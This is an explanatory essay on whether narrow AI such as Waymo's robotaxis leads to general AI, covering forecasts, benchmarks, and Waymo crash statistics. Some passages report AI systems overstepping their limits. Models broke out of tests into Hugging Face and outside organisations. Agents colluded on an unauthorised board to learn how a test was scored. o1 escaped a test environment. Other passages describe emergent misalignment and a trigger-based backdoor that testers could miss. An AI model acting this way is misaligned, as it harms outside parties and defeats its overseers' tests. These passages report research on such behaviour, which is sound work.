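Alexander doubts that hours of use are the right measure. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a disastrous policy from a chatbot in one session. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably counted different things, and neither measures how often AI acts unchecked,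 which matters more to the risk of catastrophe than the number of users.

### Speed limits inside the laboratories

Alexander also argues that the boldest users, rather than average ones, will determine how quickly AI is adopted. In 2025 the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its developer briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. A cautious hospital may wait ten years to adopt a new system, but that doesn't slow adoption elsewhere.

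Alexander was replying for the team behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI laboratories automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. He says the team disagrees most with Narayanan and Kapoor about this kind of self-improvement, which it expects to begin within two to ten years. In that scenario, the laboratories are among the first to adopt each new system. They know the technology better than anyone, and little regulation applies to their internal use of it.

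The laboratories' own figures suggest he is right about their speed. Google said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code, and Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at 30% in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so the increase took little more than a year. The companies may count differently, and none of these figures comes from an independent audit.

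OpenAI reports a similar change. Many of its researchers and engineers describe their jobs as fundamentally different from two months earlier, according to a company statement quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). Part I predicts that within a year or two each leading laboratory will have the equivalent of tens of thousands of workers, and later hundreds of thousands, most of them AI.

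Faster coding speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project still takes 55% as long as before. The other half of the work limits any further gain until AI can do it too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect limits outside the laboratory. A new medicine still needs trials, and a new economic policy has to be tried on real people. They think these limits would prevent self-improving AI from becoming superintelligent, although they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start to improve itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander recalls that sceptics once said AI would need billions of dollars of computing power "magically", and that companies then got it by ordinary means.

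The outside limits are also much weaker for software that acts on other software. A drug trial takes years however clever its designer is, but OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face without anyone there adopting them first. The limits that slow public products therefore don't apply to everything a laboratory builds.

### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people do at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand tasks over to AI gradually and most people to find other work. They also agree that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, the result will not be normal.

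The two sides therefore disagree less about today's products than about how general AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can build strong AGI just by scaling up language models, because strong AGI will need the same slow, real-world feedback that cars needed. *AI 2027* forecasts that automated research will get there sooner. Three of its authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates when they signed the statement.

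Everyone who signed also accepts that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. This weakens the argument about the paperclip robot, since a system could do well in its early jobs and still have a hidden fault. The statement proposes treating every AI as possibly misaligned and keeping it from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Slow deployment helps with this only if people refuse to hand over that control.

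Their joint statement says that AI won't be able to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI, but this expectation already needs qualifying. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google hadn't released the code or checked whether the agents had copied it. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help. The *AI 2027* team had allowed for something like this in a note to the statement, saying that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

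## Whether narrow systems lead to general ones

A narrow product could help someone build general AI by supplying techniques, training data, money for chips, or trained people. Researchers have worked on self-driving for more than thirty years, and companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on it, but so far its developers seem to have used more from general AI than they have contributed to it.

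### What self-driving has supplied

Driving research has produced some techniques that are useful elsewhere. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a van by copying a human driver. The human stayed in lane, so the training data had no examples of recovering from a drift. Pomerleau added them by shifting the recorded images sideways, as if the van were off course, and pairing them with the steering that would bring it back. Any system that learns by imitation can have trouble recovering from its own mistakes, including a language model that makes an error early in a long answer.

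Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and tested mainly on translation. Translation is a narrow task, and Bar-Hillel was writing about it when he complained of the first-step fallacy. So narrow work can lead towards general AI, but it is hard to tell in advance which narrow work will.

Driving data have had less use outside driving. Waymo's cars record camera images, laser measurements and radar readings over millions of miles a week, while the companies that train language models mainly want text and computer code. The data are more likely to be useful for robots, which also have to move around people and objects. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in 2025 that the company's methods for simulating driving also worked for its humanoid robot, Optimus. If so, driving data can help with a second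 physical task, but that task is still very different from most intellectual tasks.

Robotaxis haven't paid for much general AI, since Waymo still relies on investors. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, earned $1.7 billion from the car industry in the financial year to January 2025, or about 1.3% of its revenue. That figure excludes the data-centre chips that Tesla buys to train its software. Tesla is the main exception, because it agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's general AI company. In 2024, CNBC reported that Musk had told Nvidia to send his other companies thousands of chips meant for Tesla. Musk ran Tesla, xAI and the other companies, so this is weak evidence of where another carmaker's money would go.

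People move between narrow and general AI work in both directions. Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI, led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022, and then returned to OpenAI for about a year. Waymo (2026) thanks 22 people at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's general AI laboratory, for help with a single simulator. These examples are too few to show which field has gained more from the other.

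### General AI inside the car

Waymo's early software, like its competitors', used many specialised programs, including separate ones for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and detecting traffic light changes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this approach becomes impossible to maintain at a large scale, and a few large models work better. In 2024 Drago Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, said the company had an opportunity to combine ideas from self-driving with generative AI.

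*EMMA* (2024) was an experiment in driving with Gemini, Google's general model. The researchers turned each part of driving into a question about camera images. To plan a path, for example, the model wrote out the car's future positions as text. It could also list nearby objects or describe the layout of the road. A single model trained on several of these tasks did as well as models trained on each one separately, and sometimes better, though all the tasks were about driving.

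The system in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines general knowledge with faster, specialised software:

1. One component merges camera, laser and radar readings, so that the car can react quickly to nearby objects.
2. A vision-language model, which can relate images to text, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini and then adapted it with driving data.
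3. A third component uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.
4. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the next lane is clear, software that looks only for free space might drive past the flames. The vision-language model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn round.

The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. Even then, Waymo has found vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive by themselves, so it uses them to give hints to the driving software.

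General AI also helps Waymo simulate situations its cars have never met. Its simulator builds on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, whereas most driving simulators learn only from road recordings. Waymo adapted it to produce laser measurements as well as pictures, and engineers can type a request for a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. This helps with the rare situations that worry Brooks, although a simulated elephant that looks convincing may not move like a real one. Waymo hasn't published figures showing how much these scenes reduce crashes.

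Other companies have borrowed from general AI in similar ways. Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a driving model that produces verbal explanations of its decisions and builds on a broader Nvidia model for reasoning about the physical world. By contrast, in 2023 the British company Wayve trained GAIA-1, a model that generates video, on 4,700 hours of driving in London. It could produce realistic new street scenes, but learning to predict traffic didn't make it a general AI.

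Musk has long argued that self-driving depends on solving "real-world AI", and in 2022 he wrote that Tesla's AI might play a role in AGI because it trains against the outside world. These claims could mean that driving requires general AI, or that driving is a good way to develop it.

The first claim is wrong about driving within limits. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Driving anywhere without help might require much broader knowledge, which would explain why Waymo has since begun using Gemini.

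Musk's own companies provide evidence against the second claim. When he wanted to build a general AI, he founded xAI, which developed Grok as a language model. Tesla added Grok to its cars in 2025 as a voice assistant, separate from the driving software. Musk could reply that Grok lacks experience of the physical world, and LeCun would agree that predicting text isn't enough. Driving data might supply something that text can't, but no company has yet shown that adding driving data makes a general model much better at other kinds of work.

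### How predicting words produced broad abilities

Language models became general by learning to do one thing. In the first stage of training, a developer takes a passage of text and has the model give a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The developer then adjusts the model so that it would have given the actual next word a higher probability. The penalty for each word is

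−log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth costs 3.

Suppose a passage says that a train left Leeds at 2:15, took 50 minutes and arrived at "3:05". A model that predicts only from which words often appear near "arrived at" might give "3:05" a probability of one in a thousand, for a penalty of about 10 bits. A model that can add times might give it a probability of one half. Training therefore favours changes that help the model to add, although no one set it as a task. Training on other passages favours knowledge of chemistry, contract law or how a jealous character might behave.

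Language models were trained on the narrow objective of predicting text, but the text covered almost everything people write about. A similar model trained to predict traffic would learn about braking distances and pedestrians, but nothing in its training would teach it contract law. More driving data would only improve its predictions of traffic. The success of language models is therefore weak evidence that robotaxis will become general.

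Predicting text also wasn't enough for every kind of problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, reports that models trained only to predict text did poorly on the foundation's original 2019 puzzles. Models improved when developers taught them to reason at length before answering. This works best where the model already has the relevant knowledge and a computer can check the answer, as it can with much of programming. On this account, developers extend a model's abilities one area at a time, and the model becomes general only as far as they can find relevant knowledge and reliable ways to check answers.

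### A test of unfamiliar problems

The foundation built its third test, ARC-AGI-3, to find out whether AI could learn something new without such preparation. It consists of short games on a coloured grid. A player can press a few keys or click on a square, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of human culture would be little help.

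The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five scored levels, an AI that matched the person on the first level and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

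When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both models had little help, because ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, carries forward only the notes the model writes.

Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. Some of the results were:

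| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%. But the change of harness can't account for the whole 99.9%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described giving Sol similar features, and tripling 7.8% would still give a score under 25%.

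The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The other harness is a better guide to what people can do with Astra as a product. Letting a model remember its own reasoning also gives it no hint about the game, and human players can remember theirs. ARC Prize had seen real hints produce misleading results. With a harness that researchers built after studying some of the public games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another.

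Sceptics also suspect that models have practised on the tests or similar material. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests, because Gemini 3 once used their standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation keeps most ARC-AGI-3 games private and deliberately makes these unlike the public ones, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain Astra's score, though practice on similar games could still have helped.

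The comparison with people has limits too. By saying that humans can solve all the games, the foundation means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one, so many ordinary people failed. With OpenAI's features, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The Astra run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while human testers received roughly $13 to $18 a game.

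ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games, but this proved wrong in less than six months. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals while the real world is more complicated. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports similar doubts among independent researchers. These are fair objections to calling Astra an AGI, but they no longer count against the narrower claim that a model built on current techniques can work out unfamiliar rules.

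### A test of longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

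In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need enough tasks that it fails. When a model can do nearly all of them, a few successes or failures can change the estimate by many hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem has continued. METR's charts are therefore better evidence of rapid improvement than of exactly what the newest models can do.

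Real work is also messier than a test that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI inside their own companies. He calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for vague requests and faulty tools, and that Google's do so on tasks of about 9 minutes. Estimates based on METR's test are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

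Part of this gap comes from how METR measures time. It bases its figures on how long tasks take a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the project may work up to ten times faster. A constant gap also matters less if AI keeps improving exponentially. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, AI would make up a 33-fold difference in about 20 months. Naam thinks this won't happen, because the length of the real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. Five months is a short record, but if that slower growth continues, long projects will need human help for much longer than one would expect from the charts.

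Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch tried six models on its own work, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A model can fail that standard and still do much of the job, so the result is stronger evidence that these models can't replace staff than that they can't speed up their work.

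AI seems to be speeding up work at the laboratories. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. Naam notes that Anthropic had METR remove important evidence from the public report, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending.

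If METR is right, coding assistants are a far more direct route from a narrow use to general AI than robotaxis. An assistant that only writes software can help its maker train the next general model. However, the best coding assistants already run on general models, so this is partly a case of developers using general AI to improve general AI.

### Whether tools can stay tools

Some people who fear general AI want companies to keep building narrow products. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre distinguishes between autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people can manage systems that are strong in one or two of these properties, but that nobody should build a system that is strong in all three. A robotaxi has a lot of autonomy but little generality, so it would be acceptable. Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing power companies can use to train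 and run AI, along with strict liability for developers who combine the three properties.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long written about AI risk, allow fewer exceptions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. In *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt AI trained only on biology problems, if it never learned from internet text and never reached the point of talking or planning. He would drop the exemption if it complicated a ban.

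Robotaxis could keep running under a ban on general AI, since Waymo ran them before it used Gemini. But a ban that covered Gemini would deprive Waymo of the model that helps its cars recognize a fire or interpret a police officer's hand signals. Makers of narrow products therefore have a commercial reason to oppose such a ban, even if they don't want to build general AI.

A different objection is that users will turn tools into agents, systems that take actions for themselves. Gwern's first argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is economic. People want driving directions only to reach a destination, ideally without having to drive. Human approval also slows a system down, as Omohundro argued, and once the software is good enough, human corrections may do more harm than good. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers alone, but people eventually contributed little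 beyond preparing the openings.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can try things and look for the information it lacks. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players and reached a professional standard. It then played against itself, explored positions missing from the human games, and became better than any human. An agent can also choose not to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can.

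Language models fit this second argument less well. They got much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, with no chance to try anything. Gwern acknowledges that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents this way, which suggests that a model can acquire some of an agent's abilities before anyone lets it act. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that specialised tools would still have the economic advantage.

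*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further than Gwern's economic case. It argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not engineers want this. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of a test environment to fix a broken test.

These arguments are about autonomy, and most of them don't show that a product will also become general. A robotaxi is already an agent rather than a tool, because it drives itself while a navigation app only gives directions, but it is still narrow. Companies do have a commercial reason to make a product more general when an unusual case requires knowledge from outside the task, as Waymo's use of Gemini shows. Waymo met that need by giving a broad model an advisory role and checking every path separately. A regulator could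 require other companies to do the same, but would have to inspect how each product works, because two cars that do the same job could contain very different kinds of AI.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Companies often make a narrow product by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on examples of one job. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that this can change how the model behaves outside that job. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw.

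Afterwards, the researchers asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

The change also depended on what the users in the examples asked for. When they said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security, training on the same code produced almost no misaligned answers. The model may have learned something like "act as an assistant that harms its users", which fitted the original examples and applied to other subjects too. The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. It gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present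 and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have missed the problem.

Later experiments produced the same effect with bad medical advice and with much smaller models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but much worse on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected from the model's internal activity on each one before fine-tuning. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong examples of a model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming misaligned in other ways.

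The effect has limits. Betley's team trained the model on deliberately harmful examples, which most companies would try to avoid. The team tested it by asking it questions, and a disturbing answer doesn't show that a model would pursue the same aim over a long task. OpenAI researchers also found in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the change.

A bank that fine-tunes a general model to answer questions about accounts should therefore test it on other subjects too. The implications for robotaxis are less clear, because these experiments used models that answer in text. Researchers could run a comparable experiment by training a car to park carelessly and then checking whether it also gives cyclists less room.

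## Whether a good safety record predicts later safety

Passengers and regulators judge a robotaxi mostly by how it has driven so far. In Bostrom's scenario, people judge a general AI the same way and wrongly conclude that it is safe. Waymo is the best case for studying how much past behaviour can prove because, unlike its American competitors, it publishes the mileage that outsiders need to calculate a crash rate.

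### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Waymo's latest figures, released on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while its own cars had three. For crashes with any injury, the numbers are about 1,024 for human drivers and 183 for Waymo's cars.

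The human figures start from police records, which Waymo adjusts in several ways:

- It uses crashes and mileage from the areas where its cars operate, counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
- Federal regulators estimate that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, but makes no such correction for serious injuries.
- People crash more often in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most.
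- It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars' miles, so one crash per 100 miles is the fair comparison.

The correction for unreported crashes makes only a moderate difference. Without it, Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%. The corrected human rate would have to be more than five times too high for the two rates to be equal.

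The cars do much better in some kinds of crash than in others:

| Kind of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. These include crashes where another driver ran into a Waymo, which the car often can't prevent. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, reviews the federal reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

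### Who has checked the figures

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon, Chen, McMurry, Gode and Victor published a peer-reviewed version of the analysis in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. They compared eleven types of crash, and Waymo reports that injury crashes were down by 92% for pedestrians and 96% at intersections. Suspected serious injuries were down by 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

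Unlike Waymo's crash counts, insurance claims depend on who was responsible. Di Lillo, Gode, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied Waymo's claims in a project led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A second study, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo faced two possible injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

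That second study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. However, Swiss Re did this work with Waymo, and Gode and Victor also co-wrote the crash study.

The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers started with every crash that robotaxi companies had reported to federal regulators from 2021 to 2024, then removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes. They judged that an ordinary person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police, and kept only those. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles.

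This gave Waymo 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own, although the two teams used different methods. The results for all crashes varied more between cities, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the automated driving system (ADS) companies that report to regulators, which doesn't require mileage data. The results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they can't show whether any company's vehicles crash less often overall.

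Critics accept many of these numbers but question how widely they apply. In January 2026, the journalist David Zipper answered "We Don't Know" in the headline of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026). Quartz reports similar doubts. The cars drive on mapped urban roads, the worst crashes are so rare that the counts are small, and much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The Swiss Re and IIHS studies partly address the last concern, but IIHS's president, David Harkey, warned that the federal reporting system still isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

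### From past driving to future driving

A past crash rate predicts the future rate only if the cars and the roads they drive on remain similar enough, and Waymo keeps changing both.

Waymo's safety record has so far been similar across cities. When Waymo added Atlanta to its analysis, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there, with 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, who thinks the consistency between locations strengthens the conclusions. The overall figures have also been steady. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in an earlier release, 94% fewer for the miles up to March 2026, and 95% fewer for the miles up to June. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% each time.

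Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because its cars had driven too few miles on them. Nobody could therefore have used the 82% figure to predict how the cars would handle freeway roadworks, where they had trouble in November 2026.

Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone, so the miles in which it occurs are counted as safe. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Federal regulators later found that most of the incidents in their earlier investigation had happened after the repair was complete, and in November 2026 they opened an inquiry into whether it had worked.

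The software also changes. Waymo combines its driverless miles across all software versions because smaller samples would give less certain results. This is reasonable if each version is a slight improvement on the last. But if an update introduces a serious fault, hundreds of millions of miles driven with earlier versions are little evidence that the new one is safe. The record is evidence of how well Waymo develops, tests and releases software, and it will predict later safety only while the company continues to do those things well.

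### How many clean miles prove a low risk

Suppose an event has a probability *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a system has a small, independent probability *p* of failing on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is about e^(−*np*). Statisticians rule out a value of *p* with 95% confidence if it makes this chance less than 5%. The chance equals 5% when *np* ≈ 3, so the highest value of *p* not ruled out is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials with no failure, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

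In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the required distance is about 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

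Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but the calculation assumes that nobody dies. At least three people have died in crashes that involved its driverless cars:

- In January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. The crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes how the rider fell into the road. Another car then hit the rider and fled, according to Boing Boing (2025).
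- In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into the path of Waymo. In CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, the company says its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

The first two deaths fall within the period of Waymo's latest analysis and probably occurred in two of the three crashes it lists with serious or fatal injuries. The third fits an October 2024 crash in San Francisco that Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes. A driver crossed the centre line and pushed an SUV into a Waymo waiting at a red light. If these matches are correct, human drivers started all three crashes.

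Each death increases the distance a company must drive to show that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles:

| Deaths so far | Highest expected number the record allows | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice Kalra and Paddock's average for human drivers. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. Its cars don't appear to have caused either death, but the human average also includes people who died in crashes that a driver didn't cause. A fair comparison that excluded Waymo's two deaths for that reason would have to exclude those people too.

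Measuring the death rate precisely would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. At Waymo's recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, this would take 42 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that such estimates use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for records with ten fatal crashes or fewer. A better method can make full use of a small count, but a precise estimate would still require more miles.

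Serious injuries are much easier to assess. Waymo's cars had three crashes with serious or fatal injuries when human drivers would have had 58. The highest rate consistent with that record would mean 7.8 such crashes, which is 13% of 58. Cars that seriously injure so few people will probably kill fewer too, because the same kinds of collision cause both. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, but not about any new kinds that robotaxis might cause.

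### Failures that affect every car at once

The calculation so far treats each mile as a separate trial. That is reasonable for a misjudged turn, because one car's mistake doesn't make another car more likely to turn badly at the same moment, but not for a faulty update or a network failure that affects the whole fleet.

Suppose 4,000 cars operate for five years without such a failure. If the cars can fail only independently, the company has 20,000 car-years of evidence, and the highest failure rate consistent with that record is 3/20,000 per car per year, or about one failure per car every 6,700 years. But if all the cars would fail together, the company has only five years of evidence, and the highest rate is 3/5, or 0.6 events a year. A fleet that had such an event every 20 months on average would still have a 5% chance of going five years without one.

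Adding cars doesn't help a company estimate how often fleet-wide failures happen. A fleet of 20,000 would drive five times as many miles, which would make the estimate of its crash rate more precise, but it would still gain only one year of experience with fleet-wide failures each year. To show that these failures happen less than once a century, a company would need 300 years without one. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020, but its fleet was very small for much of that time, so the early years provide little evidence about what happens when thousands of cars fail together.

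A company can collect evidence faster when it knows what might trigger a failure. If the danger is a bad update, each update is a trial, and 100 updates without a serious fault would put the risk below 3% per update. If the danger is a city-wide power cut, the company has to count power cuts like the one in San Francisco. It can only wait for triggers that nobody has thought of, so engineers also study how the parts of a system depend on one another, which can reveal a shared weakness before it causes a failure.

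### What AI agents did during tests in 2026

In Bostrom's scenario, general AI behaves well until it is strong enough to do otherwise. Several systems released or tested in 2026 don't fit that description.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

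Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and mentions an unreleased model. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's staff share the blame because they set the tests up incorrectly, but the models still breached the separation between the tests and the outside world. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

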